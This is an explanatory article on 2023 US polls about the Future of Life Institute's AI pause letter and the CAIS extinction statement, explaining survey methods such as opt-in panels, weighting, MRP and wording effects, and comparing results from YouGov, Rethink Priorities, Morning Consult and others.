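# Public opinion polls on the 2023 AI pause letter and the CAIS extinction statement

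## What the two letters said and how a poll can test public agreement

In the spring of 2023, scientists, executives and public figures signed two public warnings about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, released an open letter dated 22 March. It called for a six-month halt to training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Within two weeks of each date, pollsters were asking Americans whether they agreed, and campaigners soon cited the majorities as evidence that others shared the signatories' views. To judge those majorities, a reader has to know what each text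 asked for and how an online poll estimates a whole country's opinion from the answers of a few thousand volunteers.

### The texts and who signed them

The pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked every AI lab to stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for six months or longer. The pause had to be "public and verifiable" and cover every key actor, and governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The letter also asked policymakers for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks, and liability for harm. It specified that it was not calling for "a pause on AI development in general".

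The Future of Life Institute (FLI) returned to that limit on 31 March in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), saying that products already on the market could stay there and that only "a very small pool of actors" would have to stop anything. Kahn (2023) pointed out in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* that the letter did not define "more powerful". FLI answered that the amount of computation in a training run is a good proxy for how powerful a system is, so a pause could apply above some threshold.

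Kahn reported 1,100 signatures on 29 March, and by 5 May there were 27,565. Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak got the most press attention, but most of the prominent names listed are professors, including Yoshua Bengio, who won a Turing Award for work on neural networks, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. The heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture, also signed, as did a few DeepMind researchers. The prominent names do not include the chief executive of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. FLI admitted that people had "incorrectly and maliciously" added false names before the launch, and that some of the real signatories did not agree with every part of the letter.

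The CAIS statement is 22 words long. It states that lowering the chance of AI causing human extinction "should be a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", and it names pandemics and nuclear war as examples. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), staff confirmed each signatory by email or personal contact. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among them. This time the signatories included the heads of the leading labs, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google. Musk and Wozniak had not signed at the launch, nor had anyone from Meta. Bengio, Russell and a handful of others signed both texts. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI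 Risk* divides its signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", who include a former president of Estonia, a climate campaigner and a constitutional lawyer. People also disputed whether either list represented AI experts as a whole.

CAIS kept the sentence short on purpose. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told Roose that a long list of interventions "dilutes the message" and that brevity could unite experts who disagreed about remedies. Meyer (2023) was more critical, arguing in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* that lab leaders could sign because the sentence did not commit them to anything that might limit their options.

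A person can agree with one text and not the other. The pause letter calls for a specific action and says who should take it, how long it should last and what should happen if they don't. A supporter of the CAIS statement endorses only a ranking of risks and may hold any view about what to do next. Altman complained that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", but signed the statement two months later. Someone who finds extinction far-fetched could still want a pause, because the letter also raises propaganda and lost jobs. Rethink Priorities, a US research organisation that polled Americans on both texts, similarly cautioned in its June 2023 results that people who agree with the statement may not back specific policies, and that people may back specific policies without putting AI on a level with pandemics. Respondents may also interpret "alongside" in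 the statement differently, some as "equal to" and others as "somewhere on the same list".

Pollsters also have to shorten the text they ask about. In April, the polling company YouGov (2023) asked about "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". That wording omits the pause letter's references to GPT-4, verification and a government moratorium, so agreeing with it is not quite the same as agreeing with the letter.

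### Opt-in panels and weighting

The classic way to poll a country is to draw people at random, so that everyone has a known chance of selection. YouGov and Rethink Priorities used a cheaper and faster method, the opt-in panel, which consists of people who signed up to answer surveys online. YouGov's *Methodology* describes a panel that any adult in the country can join, usually through an advertisement or a partner website, and that pays in points worth a little money. For each survey, YouGov chooses which members to invite so that the group resembles the population in age, gender, race, education and voting record. Visitors to its website can also answer some questions, but YouGov excludes their answers from the final figures because people with a special interest in a topic are more likely to take part, as a newer version of *Methodology* explains.

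For some surveys, YouGov also uses matching. It draws a true random sample from the target population, finds the panel members most similar to each person in that sample, and interviews those members (YouGov, 2024). Rethink Priorities recruited its June respondents on Prolific, a platform where people take part in studies for pay. It offered £0.60 for about four minutes and advertised the survey only as "A survey about current attitudes", so that the topic of AI would not affect who took part.

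Some people are still more likely than others to join a panel. HuffPost's *Methodology*, written for its joint polls with YouGov, gives the example of a 32-year-old white woman with a college degree, who is more likely to join than a 64-year-old Latino man with a high-school diploma. Weighting corrects for this by counting some respondents more than others. The figures in the table come from an invented poll on an AI pause.

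| Invented example | Under 40 | 40 and over | Overall support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for a pause | 45% | 65% | |
| Share of the sample | 60% | 40% | 53% (raw) |
| Share of the population | 40% | 60% | 57% (weighted) |

The raw figure is 0.6 × 45 + 0.4 × 65 = 53. Using the population's shares instead of the sample's gives 0.4 × 45 + 0.6 × 65 = 57, which is four points higher even though nobody's answer has changed. In practice, the pollster weights each younger respondent by two-thirds and each older one by one and a half.

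Two age groups are easy. Cross age with education, income, race, party and state, and most of the resulting types of person will have one respondent or none. Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) is a way around that. A statistical model first estimates how each trait goes together with the answer, and types with few respondents borrow strength from similar types. The model then predicts support for every type, empty ones included. Finally the pollster averages the predictions in their true population shares:

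$$\text{estimated support} = \frac{\sum_j N_j\, p_j}{\sum_j N_j}$$

Here $N_j$ is the number of people of type $j$ in the population and $p_j$ is the predicted support among them. The invented poll uses the same sum with two types and no model. Rethink Priorities modeled support using age, sex, race, income, education, party and state, plus the state's Republican vote share in 2020. It took the population shares mainly from a Census Bureau survey.

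The leading example of MRP is a poll on the Xbox gaming platform before the 2012 presidential election. It drew over 750,000 responses, only 7% of them from women, as one of the researchers recalls in Messy Matters' *Forecasting Elections with Dirty Data*. Wang, Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2015) adjusted the responses and obtained estimates in line with those of the leading poll analysts (*Forecasting elections with non-representative polls*). But votes are a favourable case. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) lists as a condition that the traits in the model be strongly related to the answer. Party and race predict a presidential vote very well, but in 2023 there was much less reason to expect them to predict a view on AI training runs.

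### The margin of error and what it leaves out

News reports usually attach a margin of error to a poll. For a simple random sample of $n$ people, of whom a share $p$ gives some answer, the 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The margin of error is about 3.1 points with 1,000 people and an even split, and about 2.2 with 2,000. If a pollster drew such samples repeatedly, the result would fall within the margin of the true figure about 95 times in 100. Weighting widens the margin because a sample carries less information when some people count for more than others. By the usual approximation, 1,000 interviews with the invented poll's weights carry as much information as about 857 equally weighted ones, so the margin grows from 3.1 to 3.3 points.

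All of this assumes random selection. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) says in *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) that the margin "does not apply to opt-in online surveys". Pollsters may still publish an interval based on a model, but AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) requires them to describe the model and how they validated its assumptions. Rethink Priorities gave intervals from its MRP model and described the model at length. YouGov reports a conventional-looking margin and warns that it covers only random sampling variation.

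A large sample reduces only sampling error. YouGov's April question went to 20,810 adults, for which the formula gives a margin of about 0.7 points. If the people on the panel differ from the public by five points, the poll is still off by five points despite the small margin. Dominitz and Manski (2024) want pollsters to publish a "total margin of error" instead, which would combine sampling error with every other kind.

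Survey researchers worry most about differences between panel members and everyone else that the weights do not capture. In the invented poll, suppose that people who join online panels like new technology more than others of their age do, and that 55% of the young and 70% of the older group in the whole population want a pause. True support is then 64%, but the weighted poll still shows 57%, because the weights correct the sample's age mix but not its members' greater liking for technology. If panel members instead worried more than their neighbours, the poll would overstate support, and nothing in its data would reveal which was the case. Rethink Priorities tested one possible source of error by reweighting its June sample by how often people use the internet, and got nearly the same results. However, no online poll can reach the roughly 7% of US adults who never go online.

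Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* shows how large such errors can be. In 2021, Pew gave one questionnaire to 29,937 Americans in three opt-in samples and three panels recruited from random addresses, and weighted all six the same way. Against 28 benchmarks from government data, the opt-in samples were off by 5.8 points on average and the random-address panels by 2.6. For adults under 30, the opt-in error was 11.2 points on the 25 benchmarks available. Much of it seems to come from what Pew calls "bogus respondents", who click through without trying to answer truthfully and mostly choose yes. In the opt-in samples, 8% of respondents said yes to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions, compared with 1% to 2% on the other panels. Better weights do not fix this problem. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability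 surveys* (2024) reweighted Pew's opt-in samples by a more elaborate method, but the average error did not fall, and in one sample it rose from 8.7 to 9.1.

These figures do not apply directly to the AI polls, because Pew did not name the vendors and its benchmarks are facts about people's lives rather than opinions. YouGov and Rethink Priorities also screen for careless answers, and Rethink Priorities dropped anyone who failed either of two attention checks. Still, an error of five or six points would not be unusual for this kind of sample, and careless respondents who tend to answer yes would inflate support for whatever the pollster proposes.

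### Wording, order and the habit of agreeing

A one-sided question can produce misleading results even with a perfect sample. Pollsters measure this effect with a split-sample test, randomly assigning respondents to different wordings so that any difference in the answers beyond chance comes from the wording. YouGov ran such a test on whether Britain should leave the European Convention on Human Rights, a subject on which few Britons had firm views. Support for leaving was 20% with a neutral question and 38% with one that gave a reason to leave, control over who enters the country. The April question on the pause resembles the second version. It mentions more than 1,000 technology leaders and their fear of "profound risks to society and humanity", and gives no argument against a pause.

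Earlier questions in a poll can affect the answers to later ones. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* reports that in December 2008, 78% of Americans said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going, but the figure rose to 88% when they were first asked to rate President Bush. Answers to a question about a pause could shift in the same way if it came straight after one about human extinction.

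Polls are also prone to acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. It is stronger in people who know little about the subject, as most people did about frontier AI in 2023. The effect can be modest. YouGov found that 22% to 24% of Britons agreed their government was doing too little for Ukraine, compared with 17% who chose "too little" when the alternatives were "too much" and "about right". It can also be large. In experiments summarised in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, Hill and Roberts (2023) gave people opposite versions of yes-or-no questions and found that acquiescence raised the measured share of believers in some conspiracy theories by more than 50%.

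Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a survey presents, is a bigger problem for polls on the CAIS statement than for polls on the pause letter, because the obvious way to poll the statement is to show people the sentence and ask whether they agree. Rethink Priorities asked about both agreement and support, varied which came first, and reversed the answer scale at random. This spreads out order effects but does little about acquiescence, since a person inclined to agree can do so whichever end of the scale "agree" is on. To measure acquiescence, a pollster would have to show half the sample the opposite claim, that extinction risk from AI should not be a global priority, and count how many agree with it.

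## April 2023: polls on a six-month pause

On 3 April 2023, less than two weeks after the date on the pause letter, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. According to YouGov's *More than 1,000 technology leaders recently signed an open letter* (2023), 69% supported a pause (41% strongly and 28% somewhat), 13% opposed it and 18% were not sure.

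Readers immediately objected that the one-sided introduction pushed people towards yes, and they wanted a question that gave both sides. The question was also vague. Although the introduction referred to "certain large-scale AI systems", someone thinking of deepfakes or military drones could support a pause on "some kinds of AI development" without having any opinion on systems more powerful than GPT-4.

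### YouGov's wording experiment

YouGov responded with a second poll, of 1,000 adult citizens, on 7–11 April. It randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of the pause question. With no introduction, 57% supported a pause and 22% opposed it. With the original introduction, the figures were 61% and 19%. A balanced version added to the original introduction that critics thought the letter "overstated risks" and threatened research with large social and economic benefits. With that version, 60% supported a pause and 20% opposed it. YouGov concluded that wording "seems to have little effect here", at least for the versions it tried.

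Other sources give slightly different figures for the same experiment. Rethink Priorities quotes support of 58% to 61%, and AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a running list of polls, gives 58% support and 23% opposition for the version with no introduction. Rounding probably explains the differences. For example, if 29.6% strongly support a pause and 27.6% somewhat support it, the total is 57.2%, which rounds to 57%, but adding the rounded figures (30% and 28%) gives 58%.

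The size of the experiment matters more. Each version went to only about 333 people, and for a difference between two groups of that size the 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.57\times 0.43}{333}+\frac{0.61\times 0.39}{333}}\approx 0.075$$

or about 7.5 points, before any allowance for weighting. The original introduction raised support by 4 points, so the data fit a true effect anywhere from a drop of 3 or 4 points to a rise of 11 or 12. An experiment this small had less than a one-in-five chance of picking up a real effect of 4 points. To have four chances in five, YouGov would have needed roughly 2,400 people per version. Its first poll was easily big enough: splitting those 20,810 people three ways would have cut the margin to about 1.6 points.

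The experiment rules out a very large effect, like the 18-point shift YouGov produced in British opinion on the European Convention on Human Rights. The one-sided introduction didn't create the majority for a pause, since 57% supported one without it, but it could still have added several points. The balanced version was not perfectly balanced either, because it set more than 1,000 technology leaders against unnamed "critics".

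### Why support fell from 69% to 61%

Support for a six-month pause fell from 69% on 3 April to 61% about a week later, and opposition rose from 13% to 19%, although both polls used the same wording. The margin of error for the change in support is a little over 5 points, and chance alone would produce an 8-point gap about three times in a thousand. Weighting makes such a gap somewhat more likely, but not enough to dismiss the fall as noise, so something else changed between the two polls. There are several possible explanations.

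One possible explanation is timing. YouGov noted that its first poll came shortly after the letter's release. By the second week, more people may have heard from the letter's critics, or people may have become less alarmed.

The population also changed, from all adults to adult citizens, but this can't explain much of the 8-point difference. Fewer than one in ten US adults are noncitizens. Even if noncitizens were a full tenth of adults and every one of them supported a pause, 69% support among all adults would mean about 66% among citizens, a difference of only about 3 points.

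The effect of question order is harder to judge. In the first poll, YouGov asked about a pause right after asking how likely AI was to overtake human intelligence. In the second, it dropped the intelligence question and asked about a pause after a series of questions on how humanity might end. Support fell, even though one would expect questions about extinction to raise it. Perhaps AI seemed less urgent next to nuclear weapons and world war, which YouGov also listed.

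The two samples may also have differed in ways the weights missed. YouGov collected the first poll's answers in one day and the second's over five, and people who answer an invitation immediately may not be typical. However, 46% of respondents in both polls were concerned that AI would end the human race. If the first sample had simply been more worried about AI, that figure should have fallen in the second poll too, unless YouGov's changes to the questions offset the difference. Timing and question order are therefore likelier causes, but YouGov changed both at once, so its data can't separate their effects.

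### Morning Consult and Rethink Priorities

Another polling company, Morning Consult, interviewed 2,203 adults online on 3–6 April, at the same time as YouGov's first poll, for its *National Tracking Poll #2304010* (2023). It asked whether they supported "a pause on the development of advanced AI"; 56% were in favour, 21% were against and 23% gave no opinion. The question did not specify how long the pause would last or who would have to stop. All respondents had already read in an earlier question that Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and others had called for a pause. Still, the result is almost identical to the 57% that YouGov got a few days later without an introduction. This is slight evidence against timing as the explanation for YouGov's fall, because a plainer question was already getting 56% while the letter was fresh news.

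Morning Consult also asked about an international agreement on the use of AI, a much milder measure than a pause in development. Support was 59%, only 3 points higher than for the pause, and again 23% had no opinion. The similar results suggest that many respondents were expressing a general wish for caution rather than a judgement on a pause in particular.

Rethink Priorities ran its own version later in the month. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) describes an online poll of 2,523 people recruited on Prolific, of whom 2,444 gave usable answers and passed the attention checks. Elsey and Moss estimated national opinion using multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP). The report dates the poll to 14 April throughout. The version that Rethink Priorities posted on the Effective Altruism Forum gives 14 April in the summary but 21 April in the appendix,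 which looks like an error.

Elsey and Moss wanted to reduce demand effects, where people give the answer they think a pollster wants. Their question therefore mentioned only "some" technology leaders in favour of a pause and gave a short counterargument from "other technology leaders". They estimated that 51% of adults would support a pause, 25% would oppose it, 20% would be neutral and 4% would answer "don't know". The table compares this with the other April results. Its last column excludes people who did not take a side.

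| Poll (2023) | People asked | Support | Oppose | Neither | Support among those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April, original wording | 20,810 | 69% | 13% | 18% | 84% |
| Morning Consult, 3–6 April | 2,203 | 56% | 21% | 23% | 73% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April, no introduction | about 333 | 57% | 22% | 21% | 72% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April, original wording | about 333 | 61% | 19% | 20% | 76% |
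| YouGov, 7–11 April, both sides | about 333 | 60% | 20% | 20% | 75% |
| Elsey and Moss, 14 April, both sides | 2,444 | 51% | 25% | 24% | 67% |

Supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one in every row, and the 69% that YouGov published first is the outlier. Elsey and Moss suggested that their more neutral framing might explain their lower figure. That is possible, since a counterargument from technology leaders carries more weight than one from anonymous critics, but YouGov's experiment doesn't support it, because adding the critics' view changed support by only one point. The explicit neutral option doesn't explain much either, unless it mainly attracted lukewarm supporters, because the gap with YouGov's balanced version shrinks only from 9 points to 8 when people who took neither side are excluded. The remaining difference could come from the wording or from the kind of people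 who use Prolific.

Later polls found similar support. When YouGov repeated the question in June, 56% supported a pause. In July, 49% supported a legally enforced pause in a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI.

In the Rethink Priorities poll, Elsey and Moss estimated that women were more supportive of a pause than men, and that opposition was about one and a half times as high among men. Morning Consult found more support among men (61%) than women (51%), but this was because more women gave no opinion (30%, against 16% of men). Among people who did give an opinion, 73% of each sex supported a pause.

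The two polls agree more closely on party differences. Elsey and Moss found that support for a pause did not vary by political identity, although Democrats were more supportive than Republicans of a federal agency to regulate AI. Morning Consult found 58% support among Democrats and 61% among Republicans. Support among independents was lower, at 48%, mostly because more of them had no opinion.

None of these pollsters drew its sample at random. Ipsos' *Americans hold mixed opinions on AI* (2023), a poll of 1,008 adults on 20–24 April, is the closest check on their results. Ipsos recruits its panel from randomly selected addresses and gives a tablet and an internet connection to households that have none. The poll found that 71% were concerned about the impact of AI on jobs and society. According to AI Impacts, it also found that 75% thought unchecked development of AI was a bigger risk than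 regulation slowing it down, while 21% thought the opposite. Opt-in sampling alone therefore does not explain the caution in the other polls. Ipsos also asked about the government temporarily banning the use of AI systems until they are better understood, and one reader of the results reported 44% support. A ban on use would take ChatGPT away from people who already had it, which the pause letter did not propose, so the lower figure is weak evidence of how much support the letter had.

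### How worried people were

YouGov found that 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. To put that result in context, YouGov used its second poll to ask about nine possible causes of extinction, and AI ranked fifth. Two-thirds of respondents were concerned about nuclear weapons, two-thirds about world war, 53% about a pandemic and 52% about climate change. AI ranked ahead of an act of God (42%), an asteroid (37%), a global inability to have children (31%) and an alien invasion (25%).

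It's hard to believe that a quarter of Americans had been worrying about aliens. People seem to express some concern about almost any catastrophe a pollster names. Another sign of this is that only 43% were at least somewhat concerned about the human race ending when YouGov asked before mentioning any causes. That was far below the 66% for nuclear weapons and slightly below the figure for AI. These answers are inconsistent, because anyone who fears that nuclear weapons will end humanity must also fear the end of humanity. YouGov called this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of treating a specific event as more likely than a general one that includes it.

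The figure also fell in later YouGov surveys. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you* (2023) reports that 43% were concerned that November, and MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* reports 36% from a YouGov survey in late 2024.

Elsey and Moss also thought the word "concerned" was ambiguous. A respondent might use it to mean that extinction is likely, that it would be terrible, or that thinking about it makes them anxious. They therefore asked about likelihood and worry separately, and the answers showed much less alarm. An estimated 72% of adults worried little or not at all in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI, and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. This question covered all harms from AI, not just extinction.

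Elsey and Moss estimated that 9% thought AI at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. YouGov had found that 44% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would wipe out humanity, but its question set no deadline, so people could have had the distant future in mind. The answer scales also differ. Elsey and Moss offered "only slightly likely" as an option, and some people who chose it might have told YouGov "somewhat likely".

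Elsey and Moss also asked people to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction. Nuclear war got 42%, climate change 27%, an asteroid impact 9%, a pandemic 8% and AI, the lowest of the named causes, 4%. This is consistent with YouGov's 46%, because someone who fears both nuclear war and AI counts towards that figure but could give Elsey and Moss only one answer, probably nuclear war. Rethink Priorities made the same point in reply to a reader on the forum, saying that AI could be many people's second choice without the poll showing it.

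People might also have hidden their real views, for fear of sounding unhinged if they said extinction was likely or naive if they said it wasn't. To check, Elsey and Moss asked respondents to estimate the share of the population that considered extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years. The median guess was 13% and the average 18%, while 9% of respondents held that view themselves. If people's guesses about others reflect their own private views, the true figure might be a little higher than 9%. Elsey and Moss were cautious about drawing this conclusion, because people may overestimate how worried others are.

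The same respondents were fairly optimistic about AI. An estimated 48% expected it to do more good than harm, and 31% expected more harm than good. When Monmouth University asked a similar question in January, only 9% expected more good, 41% expected more harm and 46% expected equal amounts of each. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people think of hostile machines, and Elsey and Moss offered more gradations of good and harm. They warned that many answers on such an unfamiliar subject could be pseudo-opinions, made up on the spot.

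Worry about AI therefore can't explain all of the support for a pause. If 51% of adults support one and only 28% worry a fair amount or more about AI, then at least 23% support a pause while worrying little or not at all, which is nearly half of all supporters. By the same reasoning, at least 20% of adults support a pause without expecting AI to do more harm than good. To these people, a six-month pause may have seemed a precaution with few drawbacks. That would fit with Elsey and Moss's estimate that 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines.

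Elsey and Moss found that people who worried more, or who thought extinction within 50 years more likely, were more supportive of a pause, even after adjusting for age, sex, party and other traits. But older adults were less worried than younger adults and more supportive of a pause. In YouGov's second poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, twice the share among those aged 65 and over. Elsey and Moss estimated that the oldest group was the most supportive of a pause, and Morning Consult found 67% support among people aged 65 and over and 49% among those aged 18 to 34. Among the youngest adults in Morning Consult's poll, born in 1997 or later, 37% supported a pause and 38% opposed it.

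## June to September 2023: polls on the extinction statement and on slowing AI

CAIS published its statement on 30 May 2023, and within a week two pollsters had asked Americans whether they agreed with it. Rethink Priorities polled 2,407 adults on 2–3 June and estimated that 59% of the public agreed and 26% disagreed. YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023), a poll of 2,000 adult citizens on 1–5 June, found that 55% agreed and 18% disagreed. In July, YouGov asked 1,001 voters about the statement for the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), and 70% agreed and 11% disagreed, according to AI Impacts' list of polls.

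| Poll (2023) | People asked | Agree | Disagree | Neither | Agreement among those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, 2–3 June | 2,407 adults | 59% | 26% | 15% | 69% |
| YouGov, 1–5 June | 2,000 adult citizens | 55% | 18% | 27% | 75% |
| AIPI with YouGov, 18–21 July | 1,001 voters | 70% | 11% | 19% | 86% |

All three polls included the full statement, so its wording can't explain the 15-point range in agreement. Chance can't explain it either, because the margin of error for the difference between YouGov's two polls is about 4 points.

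### Why the three results differ

The June polls differ mainly in how many people took a side. In YouGov's poll, 27% answered "not sure", which is unsurprising when 42% of respondents said they had never used an AI tool and another 17% didn't know whether they had. Only 12% chose the neutral answer in Rethink Priorities' poll, so agreement was 4 points higher than in YouGov's and disagreement was 8 points higher. Rethink Priorities had also found more opposition than YouGov in the April polls on a pause, so the people who use Prolific may be more sceptical.

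When Rethink Priorities asked about support instead of agreement, 58% supported the statement, 22% opposed it and 18% were neutral. Some people who disagreed with the statement were evidently unwilling to oppose it.

The 70% in AIPI's poll is harder to explain. YouGov did the interviewing for both that poll and its own, so a difference between polling companies is not the reason. AIPI asked only voters, who were somewhat more likely to agree with the statement. In YouGov's June poll, 61% of people who had voted for Joe Biden in 2020 agreed with it, as did 56% of those who had voted for Donald Trump. The combined figure is about 59%, so asking only voters accounts for roughly 4 points of the 15-point gap.

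Fewer people in AIPI's poll avoided taking a side, possibly because of the answers on offer. But the two "neither" figures differ by 8 points, and adding all 8 to "agree" would raise YouGov's 55% only to 63%. Excluding the undecided and the non-voters from YouGov's poll raises agreement to 77%, still 9 points below AIPI's 86%.

The published questions that YouGov asked before the CAIS statement covered jobs, schools and AI-generated images, but YouGov left another 45 questions unpublished. AIPI asked voters whether they felt afraid of AI, how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by accident, and how concerned they were about a threat to the human race. AI Impacts lists all of these questions ahead of the statement. If AIPI's questionnaire ran in the same order, respondents had been thinking about disaster for several minutes before they saw the statement.

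There is some evidence against a large effect from earlier questions. When YouGov changed the questions leading up to its April question on extinction to avoid prejudicing people against AI, the share who were concerned stayed at 46%. AIPI's respondents were also not more cautious about everything: 49% supported a legally enforced pause and 25% opposed it, a weaker result than YouGov got in June for a pause that sounded voluntary. They were also willing to disagree with a statement, as 39% did with "I feel afraid of artificial intelligence". Earlier questions are still the most likely reason for the unexplained points, but only a split-sample test could have settled the question.

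In June, YouGov asked about a six-month pause without any introduction, and 56% supported it while 20% opposed it. The results were almost the same for the plain question in April and for the CAIS statement. The similarity to the CAIS result might suggest that people answered both questions from one vague feeling about AI.

The majorities for a pause and for the statement were the same size, but the breakdown by group suggests that they did not consist of entirely the same people. Among Trump voters, 70% supported a pause and 56% agreed with the statement. Among Biden voters, the figures were 57% and 61%. Women were more likely than men to support a pause (59% against 53%) but less likely to agree with the statement (50% against 60%), mostly because a third of them were not sure about it.

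### How likely people thought extinction was

People who agree that a risk should be a priority may still disagree about how large it is, so Rethink Priorities asked for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. It estimated that US adults would give an average answer of 26% and a median of 15%. The most common answer would be about 1%, and 13% of adults would say there was no chance.

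These figures can all be right because the answers are lopsided. If ten people answered 0, 1, 1, 1, 10, 20, 37, 50, 60 and 80, the most common answer would be 1, the median would be 15 (halfway between the two middle answers) and the average would be 26. If the most pessimistic person said 100 instead of 80, the average would rise to 28 and the other two figures would not change. High answers pull the average up, and nobody can answer below zero to offset them. Rethink Priorities warned that the average could mislead for this reason, and recommended that pollsters show the whole spread of answers.

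Public First (2023), a British polling company, got a much lower median with a different question. It surveyed 2,052 US adults online on 8–19 March, before the pause letter. It asked about the risk that an advanced AI would cause human extinction in the next hundred years, and offered six possible answers.

| Risk of extinction from AI | Share of all respondents | Running total among those who gave an estimate |
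|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 25% | 35% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 48% |
| 1 in 100 | 11% | 63% |
| 1 in 10 | 12% | 80% |
| 1 in 2 | 7% | 90% |
| More than 1 in 2 | 7% | 100% |
| Don't know | 28% | |

The running total passes 50% at "1 in 100", so the median is 1%, compared with 15% in Rethink Priorities' June estimate. Public First asked about a longer period, which should have made extinction seem more likely, so the periods can't explain the difference. Rounding can't explain it either. Half of the public in Rethink Priorities' estimate would say 15% or more, and would presumably have picked "1 in 10" or higher from Public First's list, but only 37% of the people who gave Public First an estimate picked one of those answers.

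Public First's list of answers probably influenced people. Three of the six answers were 1% or less, which implies that it's normal to believe the risk is very small. Hardly anyone typing a percentage into an empty box would think of 0.01%, and someone who means "very unlikely" might type 5. Public First also let people say they didn't know, and 28% did. If Rethink Priorities required a number, some people with no idea may have typed 50, meaning only that it could go either way.

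The timing of the polls may also have affected their results, since both letters and a great deal of news coverage came out between them. But Rethink Priorities found almost no change in how much people worried about AI between April and June. A randomly chosen person from the June poll had a 52% chance of being more worried than one from the April poll, where 50% would mean no change.

Public First's summary of these answers is confusing. Dupont, Wride and colleagues (2023) reported in *What does the public think about AI?* that around half of respondents put the risk below 1 in 100, while "just over a quarter (19%)" put it at 10% or more. In the table, 34% of all respondents put the risk below 1 in 100, which rises to about half (48%) when people who didn't know are excluded. The table also shows 26% of all respondents at 10% or more (37% of those who gave an estimate). That matches "just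 over a quarter", so the 19% seems to leave out one of the three highest answers.

In April, Rethink Priorities had asked people to choose from a list of worded answers, and estimated that 66% of adults considered extinction from AI "not at all likely". This may differ from the numerical answers partly because the April questions covered shorter periods, but someone could also choose "not at all likely" from a list and then type 1% or 2% when asked for a number.

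Probably few people firmly believed in a 15% chance. In the same June poll, an estimated 68% worried only a little or not at all in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI, which is odd if half the public saw at least a one-in-seven chance of human extinction within the lifetime of today's children. Rethink Priorities noted that people who answer in percentages may not grasp what the percentages imply, and it expected the answers to depend heavily on how a pollster asks. It also noted that the public's estimates were not wildly different from those of specialists, whose median in one survey of AI researchers was around 5–10%, but that resemblance doesn't mean much because the public's median moved so far with the format of the question.

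### Why some people disagreed

To find out why a quarter of the public rejected the statement, Rethink Priorities returned to Prolific and recruited 1,101 new respondents for *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. It asked them whether they agreed with the statement and had them explain their answer in their own words. Two researchers then sorted the comments of the 342 people who disagreed into themes. A comment could count towards more than one theme.

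| Theme | Share of the 342 comments |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not yet a threat | 21.6% |
| Humans will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |

Many of the people who named other priorities objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Others brought up climate change, which the statement doesn't mention. Some of those who dismissed the risk of extinction said AI needed careful monitoring for other reasons, so disagreeing with the statement did not always mean opposing regulation.

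Respondents who commented that AI was "not yet" a threat often didn't explain further, as if a future danger needed no attention now. One respondent recalled writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity. Another said their phone assistant couldn't take dictation properly. Rethink Priorities found this reasoning surprising, but acknowledged that people might have had further reasons they didn't write down, such as believing there would be time to react.

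Rethink Priorities' press release *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023), issued on 28 September, misstates how common this view was. It says 7.9% of those who disagreed thought AI was not yet a threat, but the full report gives 21.6%. The 7.9% is the share of comments that combined "not yet" with "other priorities", the most common pairing of themes.

Among respondents younger than the median age, 43.3% said other priorities mattered more, compared with 27.8% of older respondents. Rethink Priorities had not planned this comparison in advance and wanted a larger study to confirm it. The result fits the June polls, in which young adults were the least enthusiastic about the statement. In YouGov's June poll, 49% of people under 30 agreed with it and 23% disagreed, compared with 58% and 13% of those aged 65 and over. In YouGov's April poll, young people had been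 more worried than older people about AI ending humanity, so they may have objected to where the statement ranked AI rather than to the idea that AI was dangerous.

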